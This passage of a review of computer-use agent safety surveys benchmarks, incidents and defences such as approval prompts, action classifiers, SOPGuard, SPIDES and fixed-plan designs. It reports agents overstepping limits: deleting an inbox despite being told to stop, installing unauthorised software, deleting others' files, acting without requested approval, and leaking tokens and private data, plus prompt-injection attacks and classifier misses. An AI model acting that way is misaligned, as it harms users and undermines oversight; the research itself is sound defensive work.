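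*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) focuses on ordinary requests. It takes 40 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and creates 45 new versions by changing the files or settings around each task but not the request. Every version has a safe way to finish and a tempting unsafe one. In one version, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser now also holds history from other sites. An agent that deletes the entire history completes the task but also destroys records the user wanted to keep.

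Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely (62.2%). In the other 17 it reached the goal but broke at least one safety condition, and it did worst where it could overwrite or delete something. The researchers built each task around a trap, so users should not expect the same 37.8% rate of unsafe completions in everyday work. Sonnet 4.5 is also no longer current. The result still shows that an agent can score high on task completion while doing a lot of damage that the score doesn't count.

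The researchers then had a second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, check each action before it ran. In a separate test it had judged 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, the best result of any checker tested, but it was right only half the time on actions from the altered tasks. With the checker in place, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. One of those two runs now succeeded safely and the checker halted the other, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded.

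*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) uses much longer desktop tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It reports harmful side effects from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One agent uploaded a project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

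The two models also bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. This behaviour is weaker evidence of unauthorised action, because a user who wants a report may not care whether the agent clicked through the menus or read the data directly, unless the interface would have shown a warning or enforced a limit.

Some hazards aren't visible in the user's request. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests desktop agents with harmless instructions in tasks where the harm becomes apparent only along the way. *SEAM* (2026) covers everyday hazards such as allergies and medication interactions, which an agent can notice only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. It is unclear whether such actions count as authorised, since the user asked for them but would have forbidden them after learning the missing fact.

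Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano (2026), in *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents*, report that the agents installed unauthorised software every time in certain tasks. This is a serious failure, but the result does not show how common it is in other tasks. Buyers also cannot assume that a model that does well on one safety test will do well on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them in the same order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

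### Evidence from coding agents

Much of the other evidence comes from coding agents, which mostly run commands and edit files. In *SNARE* (2026), 19.51% of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions across combinations of four agents and five models. The researchers searched for scenarios likely to produce this behaviour and slightly modified each one, so the rate should be lower in ordinary programming.

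Coding agents are a useful comparison because they also have to interpret what a vague request allows. But their actions are easier to inspect. A deletion command usually names what it will delete, while a click at a point on the screen can't be understood without the screenshot. A check that works well on commands may therefore work less well on clicks.

### Lost messages, deleted branches and a home address

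Yan (2026) reports in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Li and colleagues describe how an agent can lose such an instruction. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness may replace earlier parts with a summary, which may omit the instruction. The agent then continues as though the user had never given it.

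In Anthropic's incident log, one coding agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are versions of a program stored on a server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster.

In September 2026, the Guardian reported that Meta's Muse had given out a user's home address without permission, sending a buyer to his house. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites the report as one example of the dangers of agents. Sellers often have to tell buyers where to collect an item, so an agent could easily treat sharing the address as an implied part of the job.

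The inbox and Muse incidents involved real people and accounts, but they are not evidence that an agent misread a screen. A lost instruction or an unwise disclosure could cause the same harm if the agent used a connector instead of the screen.

### Approval by app, website or action

A user might ask an agent to refund £40 to a customer through an online shop's administration page. Approval by app, which OpenAI uses for desktop control in Codex, determines whether the agent may use the browser, and approval by website determines whether it may use the shop's site. Neither would stop the agent from refunding £400 or paying a different customer. Only approval by action can show the user the amount and the customer's name before the agent issues the refund.

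Asking the user to approve each action can produce many prompts, and each prompt shows only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies cases where an action looks acceptable alone but completes something the user has forbidden. One of its prompt designs links the proposed action to the earlier steps and their combined consequences.

Users may not know who is approving an action. Michael and Roesner tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool. Codex had a clearer design. Its automatic reviewer was off by default, although turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's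 agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend to make users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely see or control. The companies may have changed the settings since, but both have continued to develop automatic review.

### Claude in Chrome's move to automatic approval

In Claude in Chrome's newer side panel, the action classifier approves or blocks steps such as opening a new website or typing into a page, unless the user chooses to approve them personally. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the classifier has access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. Claude still asks before using financial sites. Whichever mode users choose, Anthropic holds them responsible for the messages Claude sends and the purchases it makes.

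On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The mechanism comes from Claude Code, where a classifier checks every action except reading files and editing them inside the project. A fast first stage passes anything suspicious to a second stage, which reasons before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

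When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and normally looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

Anthropic reported that this classifier in Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. The company also reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%.

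If an agent proposed 1,000 actions and 10 were unauthorised (a number assumed for easy arithmetic), the classifier would miss 17% of the 10, or 1.7 on average, and wrongly block 0.4% of the other 990, or about four. Of the roughly 12 actions it blocked, about eight would be unauthorised.

The acceptance rate doesn't show how often people catch unauthorised actions. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were for unauthorised actions, a user who accepted 93% of the prompts would refuse 70. An attentive user's refusals might include all 10, while someone clicking at random would let about nine through. In an experiment that Anthropic ran through a research company, testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

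| Who checks | Unauthorised actions that run, out of 10 | Authorised actions stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Action classifier | 1.7 | 4 |
| User who accepts 93% and catches every unauthorised action | 0 | 60 |
| User who accepts 93% at random | 9.3 | 69 |
| User who accepts 97% and catches 13.6% of unauthorised actions | 8.6 | 29 |

The first figure, the classifier's miss rate, comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out unauthorised actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

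The balance also depends on how common unauthorised actions are. If only one in 1,000 actions were unauthorised, the classifier would make about five wrong blocks for every correct one. It could still be worthwhile, because a wrong block usually just makes Claude retry, while the user could lose a mailbox to a single missed action.

All these rates come from coding. Claude in Chrome applies the same mechanism to clicks and typed text on websites, so its error rates could be quite different.

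### Why vague requests defeat the classifier

Outside researchers recorded much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files, and recorded how each product's classifier handled the actions its own agent proposed.

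| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting some that belonged to another person, and the classifier approved. The benchmark's rules allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request hadn't said so. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the table, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

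Strict marking explains only part of the high miss rates. Some of the benchmark's limits, such as which part of a project to clean up, would be hard for anyone to guess, and it's reasonable to object that a classifier can't enforce a rule nobody has told it. But a careful colleague would probably not delete someone else's files without asking, even if no rule said so.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the classifiers wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of authorised actions. Using a stronger model as the classifier did not bring a comparable improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the clearer requests, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

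This fits Anthropic's account of its own classifier's errors. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. This also suggests that users can help by making specific requests. "Refund £40 on this order and change nothing else" gives the agent and the classifier much more information than "sort out this customer's refund". The evidence comes from coding tasks, but vague requests should be no easier to interpret when an agent is controlling a desktop or browser.

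### Whether people still read the prompts

The best argument for asking users to approve actions is that they know what they meant. A user can recognise a colleague's file or the wrong customer even if the request never mentioned either. Anthropic concedes that automatic approval is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every approval prompt, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

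Many people don't read every prompt. In the experiment behind the 13.6% figure, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, during which the research company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that the classifier would have allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

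The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with their own files at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says automatic approval lets customers get more done. But the testers' low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they had equally little at stake throughout.

Users' behaviour outside the experiment is consistent with its findings. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned permission checks off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt had shown a command without explaining its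 effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

Anthropic also compared Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so neither figure is the chance of harm in an ordinary session.

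People review requests more carefully when the question is worth their attention. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users were reading the plans.

Yan tested approval prompts on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the actions that a model selected for review, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

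| Method | Share of the seven extra actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| Review by a model first | 53.9% | 10 |
| The user's own rules | About 40% | 10.9 |

These participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they saw only a few prompts, each in plain language. A prompt such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is much easier to judge than a shell command.

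The reviewing model referred all seven extra actions to the user, but participants then approved 46% of the prompts. Even a classifier that detects every problem gives limited protection if users approve the actions it flags.

Setting rules in advance didn't solve this either. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still went through prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they saw. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

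Some approvals were reasonable. In all three groups, more than 80% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might appreciate. It's hard to call an action unauthorised once the user has understood and approved it. It's more worrying that 35% of those who approved every action individually, and larger shares of the other two groups, let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

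Overall, the evidence favours an automatic check for routine actions and a few clear questions before payments, deletions and messages to other people. Asking about every click wears down the user's attention before an important question appears, but some questions are needed because the classifier would otherwise have to infer limits that only the user knows.

### Predicting what the user would choose

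Another way to reduce prompts is to learn from a user's earlier answers. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in situations involving health, finance and entertainment. They then built a system to predict each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of people who had answered similarly.

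The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. With no history for the user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and the user's answers to one to four earlier requests raised that by 10.8%. When the system made only the predictions it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but somebody would still have to make the remaining decisions.

An accuracy of 85.1% means about 149 wrong decisions in 1,000. Some would merely withhold data the user was happy to share, while others would disclose private data. The study also covered only data sharing, and a person's willingness to share a date of birth is little guide to whether an agent should delete a file.

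Accuracy here means agreement with the participants' choices, and Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much access. A system that learns from those choices will reproduce the mistakes. If it learned from someone who approves 97% of prompts out of habit, it could reach 97% accuracy by approving everything.

Researchers are still comparing ways to involve the user. Members of the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab used a framework called Janus to evaluate six designs for a permission assistant, according to the lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*. Janus can turn a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan, tests with simulated users showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. For example, a user who lets an agent send an address to a courier may not want it to give the same address to a stranger buying a bicycle.

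## Limits that hold even when the model is deceived

An action classifier can misjudge a request, and a tired user may approve almost anything. Some limits work without relying on either. For example, an agent can't reach the user's bank account through a browser that has never signed in to it, even if a hostile page has deceived the model. David C recommended this kind of limit. Every such limit also blocks some legitimate work, and a few depend on a model more than they seem to.

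### Separate browsers, accounts and machines

The separate browser that Trail of Bits recommends keeps the agent from using the user's cookies, reading or adding to the browsing history, or opening data that websites have stored on the computer. The agent can still read public pages and send out anything in the chat. It can't do work that needs an account unless the user signs in from the separate browser, which brings back the risk for that account.

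A separate browser profile protects only what the browser stores. A separate operating-system account, like the one Windows gives Copilot Actions, also protects the user's files. A virtual machine isolates the whole desktop, so malware the agent installs damages a disposable computer. But the agent can't use programs or files that exist only on the user's machine, and it can still do harm through any account the user connects.

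### Keeping passwords from the agent

An agent can log in without seeing the password. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before signing in through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can hide login details behind a placeholder. When the agent types the placeholder into a form, the harness replaces it with the real password.

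Because the agent never sees the password, it can't repeat it in an email or forum post, even if it is deceived. As with Claude's 1Password integration, the agent can still act in the session after login. This limit prevents few tasks, although the user might need to help when a site asks for the third and fifth characters of a password.

Hiding login details from an agent can help it complete more tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed about 58% of Zverev's test tasks without protection and 67% with SPIDES, partly because safety filters had blocked some tasks when the model could see login details.

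### Separating user commands from web pages

Browser agents usually split their work between processes, programs that the operating system keeps apart. A background process takes the user's commands and communicates with the model, while renderer processes display web pages. This separation should stop an attacker from giving the agent commands, even if they take over the renderer showing a malicious page.

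In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions, and found that the separation failed in all nine. The background process has to receive page content from the renderers, but it also accepted commands from them without checking that the user had issued them, so an attacker could send forged instructions. The renderers also had access to the agent's stored data, including past conversations and the keys for its model service.

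Lee and colleagues recommend that the background process verify where each command came from and protect it from alteration. They also recommend that the process send the renderers as little information as possible and restrict which stored data each process can read.

Unlike the attacks on Claude in Chrome, these require a browser bug that lets the attacker run code inside a renderer. Researchers disclosed such a bug in Chrome about every two months, on average, between January 2023 and December 2025. Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes.

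Proper separation would stop a web page from posing as the user, but it wouldn't stop prompt injection, because the page's text still has to reach the model. Separation would remove very little useful functionality, mainly features that let a website start a task, like the one that made ShadowPrompt possible.

### Chrome's limits on sites

A list of permitted sites, such as the one OpenAI offers in Codex, can keep the agent away from the user's bank during a task that doesn't involve it. The agent can still do anything on the listed sites and carry data between them. A strict list also rules out open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which sites the agent will need.

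Google's Agent Origin Sets are meant to choose the sites automatically for each task. Parker's design has two sets, one for sites the agent may only read and another for sites where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to put a recipe's ingredients into a supermarket basket, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket writable. An injected comment on the recipe page then couldn't make the agent post the user's address there, because the agent couldn't type on that site.

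Chrome enforces the sets, but a model helps to choose them. When the agent tries to open a new site, a separate model judges whether the site is relevant to the task. This model doesn't receive page content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. It could still make a mistake, and if it rejects a site that the task unexpectedly needs, the task will stall. A user can inspect a fixed list much more easily than the model's judgements.

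The design also prevents the model from seeing embedded frames that come from unrelated sites, including many advertisements. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows it only if the address is known and public. Otherwise, an attacker could have the agent put private data in an address and open it.

Chrome did not have the separate read-only set at first. In December 2025, it tracked only the sites that the agent could both read and change. This may explain why Gemini could still read frames from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it about two months later. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) again described a limit to sites relevant to the task, but did not mention a read-only set. Companies can also apply their own rules to stop an agent from opening or exporting data that the employee isn't allowed to open or export.

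### How SOPGuard tracks data between sites

Lists of sites don't record where a piece of text came from. SOPGuard does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built it to restore the protection that the same-origin policy gives against ordinary web code, and added it to an open-source browser called BrowserOS. Suppose an agent reads a user's bank balance and later visits a forum:

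1. When the agent reads the bank's page, SOPGuard stores the text along with the bank's origin.
2. If the agent produces new text, such as a summary of the user's finances, SOPGuard has the agent identify which stored items it used. The summary inherits the origins of all those items.
3. Before the agent types the summary into the forum, SOPGuard compares the summary's origins with the forum's.
4. If any of them differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows the user both sites. The agent can type the text only if the user approves.

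Wang and colleagues also created SOPBench, which measures how often agents transfer data between sites without permission. It pairs ten kinds of page that contain private data, such as banking and email, with five kinds where a leak could do damage, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In most tests, the agent handled private data for the user and then visited a page with an injected request for that data. A leak counted only if the exact data appeared on the second page.

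ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. For hand-written injections against BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, the leak rate ranged from 3% for personnel data on Reddit to 100% in most Google Forms tests.

Some leaks happened without an attacker. The researchers embedded a private page as a frame inside another site's page, then asked BrowserOS to summarise everything and type the summary into the outer page. BrowserOS copied private data every time, but never did so when it visited the two pages separately with no injection.

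SOPGuard cut the violation rate to zero in both kinds of test. It had little effect on ordinary tasks, as these results with GPT-5.4 show:

| Test | Tasks completed without SOPGuard | Tasks completed with it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 32.8% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| WebArena-Infinity Hard | 22.0% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| REAL | 15.6% | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Harmless SOPBench tasks | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |

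None of the differences in completion was statistically significant. Across the three models tested, the tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer.

The weakest part of SOPGuard is the second step, which relies on the same model that the attacker may have deceived. If an attacker used an injection to convince the agent that the summary of the user's finances came only from the forum, SOPGuard would let the summary through. Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind, and even the most effective raised the violation rate only slightly. GPT-5.4's labels also closely matched human labels, with an average overlap of at least 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a smaller model was less accurate. SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by labeling all new text with the origins of every page the agent had read, but it would then interrupt the user far more often.

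SOPGuard doesn't prohibit any transfer outright, but an unattended agent would have to stop and wait for a user's approval. In Zverev's tests, users had to approve an average of 0.22 requests per completed task.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

A stricter approach is to plan every step before the agent reads any untrusted text. It uses two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. A planner writes the plan from the user's request but never sees the web page or email. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and answers questions about it, but can't act. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the model that reads it can't forward anything, and the plan doesn't include that step.

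This works best when the agent uses structured tools, because a command to send a message always does the same thing. But a click at the same point could open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen, and a planner without access to the screen can't predict which.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepares for whatever might appear by writing a program with many branches. For example, the program might query the quarantined model to check whether a cookie notice is visible. If one is, the program gets the position of the close button from the model and clicks there. Otherwise, it goes on to the next step. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for plans in AgentDojo, where agents use structured tools.

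The researchers report that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld. That figure is for 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With the design in place, it completed 31 of them (28%) in one try and 62 (57%) in at least one of five tries. A user would get the higher rate only if something could reliably identify the successful try. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

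Text on the screen can't add a step to the plan, but it can affect which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to an attacker's site, and neither of two additional checks reliably prevented it. The design also rules out tasks in which the steps themselves come from untrusted text, such as following a setup guide that a stranger posted.

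### Letting the planner see the trusted parts

A planner can do more if it sees the parts of the screen that an attacker can't write to. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides reviews, messages and other untrusted content on a web page but leaves the menus and buttons visible. The planner can ask the quarantined model about a hidden area, but the answer has to be a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, none of which can contain a new instruction.

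On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks with this protection as without it, and the median cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. But the agent couldn't report which new feature someone had requested on GitLab, a site for software projects, because the answer had to be free text. It could complete such tasks only if the user approved the text before the planner saw it.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, extend this approach to the whole desktop. Their system, SA-CUA, first covers everything, then uses the accessibility tree to uncover the parts it can trust. If the planner needs a value from a covered area, such as the name of a software package in a forum post, SA-CUA checks it against an independent source like the user's request or contact book. The planner can read the value only if the check succeeds.

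The table compares SA-CUA with Foerster's fixed plans and with no protection, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner.

| Test | Tasks completed without protection | With a fixed plan | With SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mixed in with useful instructions | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attacks that replace a value the task needs | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
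| Web tasks from Nikolić and colleagues, no attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against either protected agent. Against the unprotected agent, 46.2% of the attacks in the first row and 43.6% of those in the second succeeded in at least one of three runs. SA-CUA kept much more of the agent's usefulness than a fixed plan did, but when there were no attacks, it still completed only about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. The fixed plans failed every multi-step task in the email program Thunderbird.

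SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching. It can't safely buy a laptop that meets some condition if the seller's description is the only way to check. It protects the agent from outside manipulation but doesn't guarantee confidentiality, so the agent could still post private information in public.

Covering the right content is difficult. Nikolić and colleagues mostly assume that website owners will mark what to cover. When they had a model choose instead, it missed about a tenth of the kinds of untrusted content on GitLab and none on Reddit. Seip and colleagues tested the same method on more sites with a broader definition of untrusted content, and it left 37% to 44% of untrusted free text visible. SA-CUA left none visible but also covered 56% to 77% of the trusted items on web pages, which helps explain why it couldn't complete some tasks.

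Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how well the model resists attacks by itself. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder attacks against Claude with Anthropic's normal safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails and sent a sales report to an impostor. Ten attacks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe without further limits, but its users would currently give up a lot of useful work for the stronger guarantee.

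### Applying the limits to the customer record

In the earlier example, the agent copies a customer's new phone number and address from an email into a customer database. Suppose both the mailbox and the database are websites, and the email comes from an attacker who wants other customers' details.

| Limit | What it would stop | What the agent could still do | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
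| Separate profile, signed in only to the two sites | Access to the user's other accounts | Anything the two accounts allow | Little beyond the time to log in twice |
| Virtual machine | Damage to the user's own computer | Anything the two accounts allow | Files and programs on that computer |
| List containing only the two sites | Sending records to the attacker's website | Emailing records to the attacker | Looking up the address on another site |
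| Hidden passwords | Copying a password into a reply | Acting in both signed-in sessions | Very little |
| Process separation | Forged instructions from a web page | Following instructions in the email | Almost nothing |
| SOPGuard | Copying records into an email without approval | Forwarding other emails from the same mailbox | The ability to leave the agent unattended |
| Chrome's full design, with the mailbox read-only | Sending, forwarding or deleting email | Changing the wrong record | Having the agent find and open the email |
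| Fixed plan | Adding a step, such as exporting all the records | Saving a false number | Probably the task, if two customers have the same name and the plan didn't allow for it |
| SA-CUA | Acting on a number or address that no trusted source confirms | Disclosing private data by mistake | Probably the whole task |

SA-CUA would probably fail because the new address isn't in the contact book or other trusted sources yet. SOPGuard would interrupt the copying the user asked for because it moves the phone number from one site to another. If the database were a desktop program, Chrome's site limits and SOPGuard would not protect it.

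A useful combination would be a read-only mailbox and a separate database account that can edit only contact details. An attacker then couldn't get the agent to email or delete anything. But the agent could still save a false phone number, because the software can't distinguish it from a correct one. Somebody would have to confirm the change with the customer, preferably by calling the old number.

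### Hostile text and private data on the same site

Many of these limits treat a website as either safe or unsafe, but mailboxes, social networks, workplace chat and shared documents contain both text from strangers and the user's private information. Trail of Bits demonstrated the problem on Instagram, where an attacker's direct message made an agent collect contact names and parts of other messages. The agent could also have sent this information to the attacker through Instagram's own chat. A list of permitted sites would not have prevented that, because the attacker's message, the private data and the chat were all on the same site.

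Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard on 28 linked test websites with 56 attacks, 26 of which stayed within a single site. Depending on the model, between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded. Some of the successful attacks kept the data on one site, and others triggered unauthorised actions without copying anything between sites. The researchers assumed that the attacker could usually choose the agent's next actions once the model had read hostile text, so the results are much higher than an ordinary user would face. The rates measure the share of attacks that only the model's own resistance would stop.

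SPIDES addresses this by labelling parts of a page rather than whole sites. Each site's operator marks which parts outsiders can write and which other sites may receive each piece of private data. The harness hides both kinds of content from the model until the agent asks to see it. Once the agent has read untrusted text, SPIDES requires the user's approval for any click on a site where the user might have an account.

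No attack succeeded against SPIDES. It completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 86%, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent. Users had to approve an average of 1.84 requests per completed task, about eight times as many as with SOPGuard. The researchers assumed that users would never approve a harmful request, which few real users could manage.

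SPIDES also needs website operators to add the labels and keep them accurate as pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. The labels identify websites, so they can't always distinguish between recipients on the same site. A message to an attacker can leave through the same mailbox as one to a colleague, so the user would still have to notice the wrong name in the approval request.
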